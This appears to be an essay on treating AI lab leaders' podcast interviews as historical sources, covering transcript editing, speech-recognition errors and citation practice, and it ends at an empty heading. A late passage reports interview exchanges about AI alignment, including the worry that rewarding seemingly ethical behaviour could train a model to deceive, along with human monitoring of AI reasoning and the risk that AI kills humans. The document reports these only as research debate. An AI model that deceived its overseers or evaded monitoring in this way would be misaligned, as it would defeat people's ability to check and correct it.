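# Long podcast interviews with the leaders of frontier AI labs as historical records

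## Which interviews these are and what kind of source they make

Long podcast interviews with the leaders of AI companies usually run one to three hours. A company's head or chief scientist talks with a host about the technology, its dangers and its future. The genre dates from about 2019. Most of the important interviews appeared on two shows, the Lex Fridman Podcast, hosted by a computer scientist, and the Dwarkesh Podcast, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. Archivists have begun to keep the recordings. Marquette University's collection of videos of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, lists Zuckerberg and Patel's *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus* (2024) as number 409.

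The guests run or helped found frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, though each speaker uses a different threshold. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, defined it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. A timeline is a speaker's stated view of when a given level of AI will arrive. Legg gave a timeline of around 2028 for AGI in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

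Historians who use these recordings want to know what each speaker said, whether it changed over the years, and whether the speaker meant it. They can mostly answer the first question from a single recording, but they need several recordings and outside evidence to answer the other two.

### The speakers and their posts

Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google bought the company, merged it with another of its research teams in 2023, and named Hassabis chief executive of the merged lab, Google DeepMind. Hassabis spoke as head of DeepMind before the merger in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#299* (2022). He was running the merged lab by the time of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), and still was in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#475*. By then he had also won a Nobel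 Prize for predicting protein structures with AI. Legg spoke to Patel as Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

Hassabis has changed jobs since giving the three long interviews listed below. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the change on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over, as 9to5Google reported in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) places the move in the context of delayed models and a series of prominent departures. At the time of the interviews, Hassabis was responsible for shipping products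 as well as for research.

Ilya Sutskever changed companies between interviews. He was co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*#94*) and the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, 2023). Dwarkesh Patel went to OpenAI's offices for the 2023 interview. Sutskever then took part in the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left in 2024 and founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Its strategy is a main subject of his November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*. His change of employer is one possible reason for any differences between his 2023 and 2025 statements.

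Altman held the same post in both of his interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *#367* (2023) and *#419* (2024). Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, was chief executive of Anthropic in all three of his: *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *#452* (2024) on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and *Dario Amodei* (2026), again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Zuckerberg led Meta in both of his Dwarkesh Podcast interviews, *Mark Zuckerberg* and a second in 2025. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI and head of SpaceX, appeared on the same podcast in *Elon Musk* (2026).

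These seven men are not independent witnesses. Fridman's 2024 conversation with Altman opens with the boardroom crisis, then turns to Sutskever and then to Musk's lawsuit, according to the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast page. Amodei tells stories about Sutskever. Two of the seven may agree about an episode in OpenAI's past because they have compared memories for years, or disagree because they are opponents in business or in court.

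| Date | Guest and lab | Host and show | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Sutskever, OpenAI | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | over 1 h 32 min | Deep learning, language models, how to build AGI |
| July 1, 2022 | Hassabis, DeepMind | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | 2 h 17 min | DeepMind and its science |
| March 25, 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | 2 h 28 min | GPT-4, ChatGPT, the future of AI |
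| March 27, 2023 | Sutskever, OpenAI | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 47 min | Time to AGI, leaks and spies, alignment |
| August 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 h 59 min | Scaling, bioterrorism, alignment |
| October 2023 | Legg, Google DeepMind | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 44 min | Measuring AGI, the 2028 forecast |
| February 28, 2024 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 h 2 min | Scaling, planning, theft of models |
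| 2024 | Altman, OpenAI | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | over 1 h 57 min | Board crisis, Musk's lawsuit, GPT-5, AGI |
| April 18, 2024 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 h 18 min | Llama 3, open release of models, energy |
| November 11, 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | 2 h 40 min of over 5 h | Claude, safety levels, regulation, timelines |
| Spring 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | over 1 h | Llama 4, benchmarks, products |
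| 2025 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | over 2 h | Simulating reality, physics, video games |
| November 25, 2025 | Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | over 1 h 32 min | Why models generalize badly, company strategy |
| February 5, 2026 | Musk, xAI and SpaceX | Patel and John Collison, Dwarkesh Podcast | 2 h 49 min | Data centers in orbit, robots, xAI |
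| Early 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | over 1 h 47 min | Scaling, economic spread, computing power, China |

The coverage is uneven. Legg's single episode lasts 44 minutes, while Amodei talked to Fridman for about 2 hours 40 minutes before two colleagues, Amanda Askell and Chris Olah, took over for the rest of the episode. Legg and Musk appear only once each, so their recordings cannot show whether they changed their minds. Altman's entries stop in 2024, though he kept giving long interviews elsewhere. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* discusses one from 2025 on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Talks outside podcasts fill some of the gaps. A month after his first interview with Patel, Sutskever answered questions in front of students at Stanford. The university published a transcript as Stanford eCorner's *Inside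 OpenAI* (2023), so a reader can compare what he told the two audiences.

Guest and date identify an episode more reliably than its title does, because both shows have changed their names and Patel has retitled episodes. Fridman's show was the Artificial Intelligence podcast in 2020, and Patel's was The Lunar Society in early 2023. An older copy of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* shows that the 2024 interview once had "Rogue Nations Threat" in its title. The current title mentions AlphaFold instead.

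Release dates can also mislead, because an interview may have been recorded earlier. Fridman told listeners that he had recorded the 2020 conversation with Sutskever before the pandemic broke out. Details in an interview or on its page sometimes help date it. In the 2026 interview, Amodei refers to January's revenue as already booked, and a sponsor's notice on the same page gives April 1 as the deadline for entries, which puts the release between January and April 1.

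Musk's interview poses a different problem. It was released twice, but both releases are of the same conversation, so one does not corroborate the other. Ma (2026), reporting for Fortune, named Patel and Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, as joint interviewers. Collison released the conversation on his own show, Cheeky Pint, as *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*.

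### The interview among other records

Historians judge a source partly by when it was made, for whom, and what consequences a false statement would have had. A podcast interview, like a letter, is often close in time to the beliefs it describes, but the speaker is addressing the general public, including investors, possible recruits and regulators, and is not under oath.

| Kind of record | When people make it | Intended audience | Cost of a false statement |
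|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast interview | During the events, or years later when the guest reminisces | The public | Embarrassment, if someone compares recordings |
| Essay | When the author chooses, after drafting | The public | Embarrassment, with no slip of the tongue as an excuse |
| Sworn testimony | Usually after the events | A court or legislature | Prosecution for perjury |
| Securities filing | On a legal schedule, or before a share sale | Investors and their regulator | Lawsuits and penalties |
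| Private email | During the events | A few named people | The recipient's trust, and exposure if a court obtains it |
| Oral history | Often decades later | An archive and later researchers | Reputation |

These interviews are closest in form to oral histories, which are also long recorded interviews. But an oral historian usually works for an archive, prepares from documents and asks about a career that is mostly over. Patel and Fridman interview people who are still competing commercially. Their guests have more to gain from their answers than oral history subjects do, and have had less time to reshape their memories.

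The legal penalties in the table mainly deter false statements of fact. A witness who lies about having sent an email risks prosecution, but one who gives an insincere date for AGI risks very little, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the witness privately expected. An oath therefore gives testimony a much greater advantage over a podcast as a record of events than as a record of forecasts.

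Audience matters even when the legal stakes are low. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects quotations on a weblog, preserved two of Zuckerberg's remarks about Meta's Llama models from early 2025. In January, when Meta reported its quarterly results, Zuckerberg told investors that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead. By May 1 he had told Patel that people need to be careful with some benchmarks and that Meta would judge itself mainly by its products. The change of audience may partly explain the difference, but Meta had released Llama 4 in between, so he also had its results to explain.

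Printed interviews and stage speeches are more carefully prepared than long podcast interviews. Hassabis's conversation with Manyika in the journal Dædalus, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026), reads as finished prose, with few of the false starts of live speech. This helps a reader who wants his considered position, but it is less useful for learning how he answers when a host presses him.

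### Speech, belief and past events

A recording is very strong evidence of what someone said. In early 2026, for example, Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He uses the phrase to mean many copies of an AI at the level of top experts working together. Readers can check that he said this by listening. The audio is safer to quote than the transcript, since editors often tidy transcripts for reading.

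What a speaker believes is harder to establish, because speakers fit their words to a purpose. In that interview, Amodei began with the weaker of two possible claims, the ten-year one, and a few minutes later told Patel, "I'm making much weaker claims here than I believe". He was separating two arguments, which is ordinary in a debate, but a historian who cited the ten-year figure as his timeline would get his view wrong.

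Hassabis described part of the same process after he closed Google's 2026 developer conference with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Hours later, in Semafor's interview *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that "we debated it back and forth" beforehand and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thought. The line could have been both debated and authentic. The debate shows that the line was a choice about how to present a belief, but not how strongly he held it.

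Speakers also leave things out. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he could not say much about how Google DeepMind was training its models. Amodei, asked that year why he expected no shortage of training data, said that for various reasons he shouldn't go into the details. Such confidence may rest on unpublished results, and would then deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, or it may rest on very little. A listener can't tell which from the recording. Bytepawn remarked that the roles of Sutskever, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shape their views. They may still be completely sincere, since people tend to believe in the strategy they have chosen.

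The interviews are weakest as evidence of past events. A contemporaneous statement is made at the time of the events or beliefs it describes, while a retrospective statement is a later account of what the speaker once did, said or believed. Guests switch between the two without saying so, sometimes within a single answer. In 2023 Amodei recalled meeting Sutskever just before OpenAI started, about eight years earlier, and hearing him say, "The models, they just want to learn." The recording proves that Amodei told this story in 2023. It is fair evidence that some such conversation took place but poor evidence of the exact words, which could have changed in his memory or in retelling over the years.

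Dates given in these interviews can also be unreliable. Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he had "all the way back in 2017", when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Moments later he said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1, its first GPT language model, in June 2018. Perhaps he meant that colleagues already had the model running in the office, or misremembered by several months. Settling when he wrote the document would take a dated copy of it rather than another interview.

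The older recordings help correct the newer ones. In 2026 Amodei said that progress since 2023 had been roughly as fast as he expected and that his basic hypothesis had not changed. But in 2023 he had said that around 2020 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, might be more efficient than further scaling, and that on this he "was not prescient". The two accounts are compatible, since a person can keep a general hypothesis while doubting the best way to pursue it. Still, a historian with only the 2026 interview would think Amodei's views had been steadier than he described them in 2023.

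Amodei's forecast about code is easier to test. He told Patel in 2026 that eight or nine months earlier he had predicted AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had mistaken the forecast for a prediction that engineers would lose their jobs. A historian can check his original statement to see whether he limited the forecast to some places.

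## How recordings and transcripts are edited, changed and preserved

Most people who quote a podcast interview work from a transcript, because they can search it in seconds, while listening to a long episode takes two hours or more. Several people and programs have usually altered the words by the time they are quoted. An editor cuts the recording, software turns the speech into captions, a person or another program rewrites the captions as readable prose, and a journalist selects a few words from that.

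### From the studio to a quotation

Cuts are the hardest changes to detect because shows rarely release the raw recording. Occasionally, a published episode includes material that could easily have been cut. Patel's November 2025 interview with Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, opens with Sutskever marvelling at the state of AI. After 45 seconds, Patel asks him, "Should we actually begin here?" The two had apparently been chatting before the planned start, and Patel kept the chat, but listeners could not have known if he had cut it.

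Automatic captions introduce errors. One reader's saved copy of Patel's 2025 page has the automatic captions above the official transcript. The captions render Sutskever's "all this Bay Area" as "all this big area" and split the first 36 seconds of a two-person conversation among three speakers.

An edited transcript leaves out some qualifiers and most of the hesitations, repetitions and false starts that a verbatim transcript includes. In a sponsor's message on the Sutskever page, Patel wrote that he wants transcripts "reworded to read like essays" and that the sponsor, Labelbox, had helped him build a tool for this. Five months earlier, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had rated language models five out of ten at jobs such as rewriting automatic transcripts, and said that he still hired a human to do it. The official transcripts from before and after the second half of 2025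 may therefore come from different processes. If a guest seems to speak more crisply in the later transcripts, the editing may be the reason.

Books and articles shorten the interviews further. Patel turned his into Stripe Press's *The Scaling Era*, and a review in American Affairs, *Between Hype and History*, described the work as "transcribing, reshuffling, and framing". The book groups short excerpts by theme and moves from guest to guest, so a reader can lose track of when each person spoke and what Patel had just asked. The reviewer then shortened one excerpt further, quoting Amodei's answer on why larger models work better as "we still don't know". In the 2023 transcript, which Patel published as *Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress*, the sentence begins "I think the truth is that". The cut does no harm here, because Amodei went on to say that nobody had a satisfying explanation, but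 in a forecast "I think" may be the only sign of doubt.

For one Patel episode, the published audio was made from the transcript, rather than the other way round. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed to talk in August 2024 on condition that his voice and image were not published. Branwen writes in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that he and Patel prepared a transcript, rearranged some questions and removed padding. Patel then performed the text with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter on screen with an animated figure. Patel tells viewers that "these are his words", which is true of the edited text. Some viewers complained about an unconvincing AI voice, though a person had read the lines. Branwen's own copy of the transcript also has later additions in square brackets, including one that begins "An example I'd give now is". For that episode, the transcript is closer to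 the original conversation than the published audio is. The lab leaders speak in their own voices in their episodes, so the audio is still the best evidence of their wording.

### One answer in three transcripts

Readers can compare three texts of Patel's second interview with Amodei, a 142-minute episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on February 13, 2026. Patel published the official, edited transcript as *We are near the end of the exponential*. The transcription service Cockatoo has posted a nearly verbatim machine transcript. The podcast site StationLM has another machine transcript under the episode's alternative title, *The highest-stakes financial model in history*.

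Patel first asked Amodei what had changed most in three years. Amodei's answer is 214 words long in Cockatoo's version and 159 in the official one, a cut of about a quarter.

| Words in Amodei's first answer | Cockatoo | StationLM | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would say" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "actually" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "I mean" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "like", as a filler | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "you know" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
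| "broadly speaking", "about", "roughly", "a little bit" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The editor removed 13 small phrases judging by Cockatoo's transcript, but only eight judging by StationLM's, because StationLM's software had already dropped the other five. Of these phrases, only "I would say" really softens a claim. The editor kept all five of the stronger qualifiers, as well as one of the two times Amodei said "plus or minus a year or two". The edits preserve the meaning of the answer, and Amodei sounds more fluent but about as sure of himself.

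The wording of the answer's last sentence, which supplied the episode's title, is less certain. Cockatoo transcribes it as a separate sentence, "We're near the end of the exponential." StationLM has the ungrammatical "for near the end of the exponential". The official transcript attaches it to the previous complaint, that people are arguing about old political issues "when we are near the end of the exponential". The editor's "when" makes explicit a contrast that Amodei probably intended. Listeners can check whether he said the word at about 1 minute 17 seconds into the audio.

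Over the next quarter of an hour, the editing removes more than filler words. In both machine transcripts, Amodei says "So in 2017" just before he describes writing "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The official transcript omits those words and gives 2017 only as the date of the hypothesis, so a reader trying to date the document would miss that he had given a year for it too. Later he recalls how unlikely his view of scaling seemed in 2019. Both machine transcripts include his remark "This is wild. No one else would even consider this", but the official one omits it. A historian of the period would want that remark because it records his memory of being nearly alone in his view.

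The transcripts also differ in how they word the interview's most quotable number. Both machine transcripts have Amodei putting the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years "at like 90%", while the official one has "at 90%". "Like" before a number often means "about", but Amodei also uses it where it means nothing, so the word alone doesn't show that he was approximating. He built the figure from two smaller risks of about 5% each, a world in which outside shocks delay everything and a remaining doubt about tasks that are hard to check, which suggests he had thought about the number. But in both machine transcripts he also calls the first risk "maybe 5%" (the official text drops the "maybe"), so "about 90%" is the fairer report of what he said.

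The same editor handled another passage well, cutting the filler but keeping Amodei's date approximate. In Cockatoo's version, he dates his forecast about code to "like, you know, eight or nine months ago or something". The official text has "About eight or nine months ago".

Two transcription programs are unlikely to insert the same phrase by mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that Amodei said "like" and "maybe". They can still make the same error, though. When Amodei imagined missiles destroying the chip factories, Patel replied, according to the official transcript, "Now you've jinxed us, Dario." Both machine transcripts instead contain something about a drink and a scenario. The official transcript is plainly better here, and readers can check it at 14:26 in the recording.

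### How often speech recognition goes wrong

Researchers usually measure transcripts by word error rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) defines it by lining up the transcript with a correct text and counting three kinds of mistake: wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I). With N words in the correct text, the rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

It can exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of extra words.

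The best recent figures for broadcast speech come from the Pew Research Center. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) compared machine transcripts of about 600 radio clips with human ones and found an overall error rate of 5.14%. The rate was 5.23% for interviews, though from only 39 clips, and 7.55% for calls from the audience. Human transcripts also varied, with a difference of 2.57% when two people transcribed the same clips separately. Amodei's first answer took about 73 seconds, and at that pace his whole episode would contain about 25,000 words. An error rate of 5.23% would mean about 1,300 mistakes. Studio recordings are probably transcribed more accurately than radio, but conversation can be harder to transcribe. *InterView-C* (2026) reports error rates of 8.0% and 10.4% for two leading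 systems on recorded survey interviews, even though the scoring ignored "um" and half-finished words.

Cockatoo's page advertises 99.9% accuracy, which would allow three or four wrong words in the first twenty minutes of the Amodei episode. The transcript prints one passage twice, which alone adds 29 extra words. It also omits the sentence in which Patel names the researcher Richard Sutton, so it is unclear who "him" is when Patel next says "I interviewed him last year".

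Error counts also show little about how much each error matters. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) points out that a lost "the" and a changed digit add about the same amount to the score. In a forecast, the digit may be the whole content. Transcripts can get technical shorthand wrong. Amodei expects "90% less demand for SWEs" (software engineers), but StationLM's transcript has "90% less demand for Swedes". Word error rate normally ignores mistakes about who is speaking. StationLM's transcript attributes Patel's challenge "By what metric?" to Amodei, and Cockatoo's has no speaker names.

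Part of the measured error comes from differences in transcription style. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared verbatim and cleaned transcripts of the same audio. The pairs contained the same content words but differed by 3.7% for prepared talks and 12.1% for meetings. Such differences accounted for about 60% of the errors that standard scoring counted against Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, on meeting speech. Speech recognition programs learn from a mixture of verbatim and cleaned transcripts, so they include hesitations inconsistently. This probably explains why Cockatoo's and StationLM's counts of "you know" disagree.

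A historian who wants to know whether a guest hesitated before naming a date has to listen to the recording, because ordinary machine transcripts are unreliable on hesitation. In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) ran another recognizer, Qwen3-ASR, on unscripted meetings in which people said "uh" or "um" 3,067 times. The output contained 201 of these, or 6.6%. Kim's add-on, which looks for signs of the missing sounds inside the recognizer, raised the share to 74.0%.

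Recognizers can also invent whole sentences. In a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that the study used more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and that Whisper invented text more often for speakers with long pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a later test in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips containing no speech. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), a likely cause is that nobody had checked the training data by hand, so silence and music were sometimes paired with unrelated text. Studio interviews have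 few long silences, so these rates probably don't apply to them directly, but a surprising sentence next to music or a long pause is still worth checking.

Official transcripts also contain mishearings. In Patel's 2023 transcript, Amodei lists "RL from immune feedback" among the ways to train a model. He surely said "RL from human feedback", the standard term for reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. A search for that term would miss the passage.

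### Retitled episodes and moved pages

The text around a transcript, such as the interview's title, changes more easily than the transcript itself. Listings of the Dwarkesh Podcast's August 2023 interview with Amodei now also carry the title *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), while Apple's podcast directory has listed it under the earlier title, *Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress*. The change makes the interview sound like a revelation rather than a survey of several subjects, and a careless bibliographer could count it as two interviews.

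The 2026 interview has two descriptions as well as two titles. On the website, Patel writes that Amodei thinks we are a few years away from "a country of geniuses in a data center". In the podcast feed, he uses "AGI" first and gives the other phrase as Amodei's way of putting it. Amodei generally avoids the term AGI, so a journalist who took the forecast from the feed would attribute Patel's word to him. Patel also uses "AGI" in two of the seven chapter headings on the website. The summary on StationLM's page makes the forecast stronger by saying that Amodei predicts the country of geniuses within one to three years, without giving a probability.

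Chapter lists can also differ between versions of an episode. The feed version of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) has a chapter called "How to think about powerful AGIs", which the website calls "Alignment". Another chapter starts at 1:20:23 in the feed and 1:29:23 on the website, so one of the times probably has a wrong digit. A reader who follows a timestamp copied from such a list can end up in the wrong part of the conversation.

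Patel has also moved his site from an address with his full name to one with only his first name. Old links may lead to an older version of a page or stop working. The older versions are useful because they preserve earlier titles. A transcript can also preserve the podcast's old name. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview of March 2023, Patel still welcomes Sutskever to The Lunar Society.

### What survives, and who may copy it

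A podcast feed is a short file that lists episodes and points to audio stored on a server. Most listening apps read the list and fetch the audio when someone presses play. If a publisher replaces the audio file, the new version reaches every app under the same title. If the publisher closes the account, the episode can vanish from all of them at once. A listing can also stay up after listeners lose access to the audio. Apple's page for the 2023 Amodei interview has carried a notice that the episode cannot play on the web in the visitor's country or region.

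Research collections preserve less than their size suggests. *SPARC* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million English-language episodes, but other researchers gathered them from public feeds in May and June 2020, before nearly all the lab leaders' interviews took place. Copyright limits other collections. *NaturalVoices* (2025) contains more than 6,790 episodes, all under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse them without asking the owners. Bestvater and colleagues deposited their radio transcripts in Harvard's Dataverse archive for long-term preservation but withheld the recordings for copyright and licensing reasons. Historians who study exact wording cannot correct a machine transcript without its audio.

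Some interviews survive because a library or an enthusiast collected them, as Marquette University has done with Zuckerberg's. Branwen keeps his own interview on his site, along with a copy of Patel's June 2025 essay and its readers' comments. Each of these copies depends on one institution or person to maintain it.

In the United States, fair use generally lets a scholar quote short passages for comment or criticism, but it gives much less protection to someone who reposts a whole episode. Courts decide each case by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying, the amount taken and the effect on the owner's market. A historian can therefore usually publish a sentence of Amodei's with its timestamp, but would normally need Patel's permission to publish the full recording. Keeping a private copy for checking quotations is safer than posting a public one.

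### How to cite an episode

A citation should let a later reader find the same words even after the title, the page or the transcript has changed. It takes five steps:

1. Identify the audio by guest, host, show and release date, and give the title as it stood, with any other title in use.
2. Listen to the passage and note the time at which it begins. Chapter lists are too unreliable for this, and so is the timing of an edited transcript if the editor has moved questions.
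3. Say which transcript supplied the wording: official and edited, machine-made, or the historian's own. Where the audio differs from it, follow the audio.
4. Record the date on which you read the page.
5. Save the page in a public web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and give the location of that copy. Check that the archive has captured the sound as well as the text, because it often captures only the text.

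A historian who keeps a private copy of the audio should record its length and its checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. If the publisher later replaces the recording, the old checksum identifies which version the historian heard.

For the 90% figure, the note would give the names of Amodei and Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast, the date February 13, 2026, and both titles. It would place the passage at about 13:51 in the audio. It would also record that two machine transcripts have "at like 90%" where the official edited transcript has "at 90%", and include the date of access and the location of the archived copy.

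## How hosts, access and sponsors shape what is said

A host influences what a guest says before any editor does. The host's question sets the subject of the answer and how exact it should be, so anyone who quotes an answer should read the question too.

### Five kinds of question

An open question lets the guest choose the subject. Lex Fridman began his March 2023 podcast interview with Altman by asking what GPT-4 was, how it worked and what was most amazing about it. Altman called it a very early AI, slow and buggy, and compared it to the first computers, but he didn't say how it worked. An answer like this shows what the guest wants to put first, but reading much into what he left out is risky because he had so much to choose from.

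Asking for a number is more demanding, though guests can refuse to give one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from 2025, Fridman asked for Hassabis's "P-Doom", slang for the probability of catastrophe. Hassabis replied that he had no number because one would imply a precision that nobody has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Fridman had made refusing easy by calling his own question ridiculous, and Hassabis used the same word about P-Doom numbers. A figure would also have been hard to interpret, because Fridman had asked about human civilization destroying itself, which could include nuclear war, while Hassabis answered about AI.

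Hosts can also quote a guest's earlier statement, which makes it harder for the guest to misremember it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel read Legg his 2011 forecast for human-level AI. Legg stood by it and said he had formed the view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Patel quoted the forecast exactly but framed his question generously. He asked how Legg had made such an accurate estimate, although the forecast date of 2028 was still five years away.

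Patel then asked what the most likely reason would be if 2029 came without AGI. Legg didn't know, and said that all the problems looked solvable with some years of research. He had just put the chance of AGI by 2028 at only 50%, so his doubt apparently came from problems he could not foresee rather than from any he could name, which the forecast alone would not have shown.

The fifth kind is the repeated follow-up, in which a host asks much the same question again because the last answer did not settle it. The clearest example in these interviews is Patel's exchange with Legg about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

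### Patel and Legg on alignment

Patel asked what it would take to align AIs at or above human level. Legg asked whether he wanted to hear what Google DeepMind was doing or what Legg thought needed to be done, and Patel chose the second. As a result, Legg covered the lab's current work in one quick list, which included studying the inner workings of models and testing them for dangerous capabilities, and spent most of the next ten minutes on a proposal of his own.

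Legg thought that trying to contain or limit a very capable system would probably fail, so it had to be ethical from the start. He wanted it to work like a person facing a hard moral choice, who calms down, lists the possible actions, works out where each would lead and judges the results. He said the language models of 2023 gave the first response they generated, which resembled the fast, instinctive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. Developers could improve those instincts with feedback from people or from another AI, as in Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI. But Legg compared this to training yourself out of a bad habit, and doubted that the result would be robust. He wanted to add a System 2 that would reason through the options step by step and choose the most ethical one.

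Patel objected that a system could predict the consequences of its actions very well and still care about the wrong ones. He asked six times over the next four minutes, in different words, how developers would give it the right values and make sure it kept them.

Legg said that the system needed a really good understanding of ethics and that people had to tell it which values to follow. Patel asked how anyone could be confident that a superhuman model had learned those values or would preserve them. Legg said it should preserve them because a system that consistently decided by its values would not act to undermine them. This explains how a system might keep values it already has. When Patel asked how it would learn them, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge", and returned to the need for better reasoning and knowledge of the world.

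Patel pointed out that those would probably improve anyway as models became more powerful, and asked what the actual technique for ethics was. Legg proposed training the system on lectures, papers and books until it understood human ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. Society would then decide which ethics it should apply, engineers would build it to follow them, and people would check its reasoning. Patel replied that a model that had read Mao would understand Maoist ethics too, and asked what would make it follow the chosen ethics instead. Legg answered that people would specify the principles and, to make sure the system followed them, would "check it as it's doing it."

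Patel also objected that rewarding a model whenever it seemed to behave ethically might train it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had some dangerous aspects. He thought it more robust to question the system at length about ethics and, once it was in use, to have people constantly examine its decisions and reasoning. When Patel asked whether Google DeepMind had a framework for this, Legg said that this was his own view and that his colleagues held many others.

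Legg's first answer sounded like a design for an ethical machine. His answers to follow-up questions showed that he had a fairly full account of how the machine would reason but no method for making it adopt one set of values rather than another, and that he was relying on human inspection to make up for this. They also established that the proposal was his and not the lab's. A historian quoting only the first answer could easily attribute it to the lab.

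Patel did not ask how people would check the reasoning of a system more capable than themselves. Legg gave part of an answer about ten minutes later, when Patel asked which safety research he was most optimistic about. Legg mentioned a project led by his colleague Geoffrey Irving, in which people use other AIs to help them judge a sort of debate about what an AI should do. A reader who stopped at the end of the chapter on alignment would miss this answer.

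### Fridman and Altman on the same problem

Seven months earlier, Altman had told Fridman he cared that OpenAI's "degree of alignment" increased faster than its models' capabilities, and that the company had made reasonable progress with GPT-4. An obvious next question was how OpenAI measured either one, but Fridman asked whether Altman had "some wisdom, some insights" about how to solve that problem. Altman had to check which problem he meant, then said he did not think "we" had "yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system". He added that training on human feedback worked at the current scale, but that maybe it was not even mostly an alignment technique.

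Altman's admission was bigger than anything in Legg's first answer, even though Fridman's question was vague. Persistence like Patel's was therefore not the only way to get candor, although it is hard to say how much the hosts contributed because the guests were different. Fridman did not pursue the admission. His next example was how an AI should answer someone who asks, "do I look fat in this dress?" The conversation moved on to differences in people's values, and Altman never had to say what was missing or what OpenAI would do if nobody found it.

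Later in the interview, Fridman asked Altman to make the strongest case for the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI will likely kill all humans. Altman agreed that there was "some chance of that", but for the case itself he recommended one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, and said he disagreed with much of it. Fridman did not ask which parts. In the 2025 interview, Hassabis himself raised the question of how to keep more autonomous systems under control. Fridman said he tended to worry more about bad actors, and Hassabis turned to that subject.

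### Criticism of soft interviewing, and the replies

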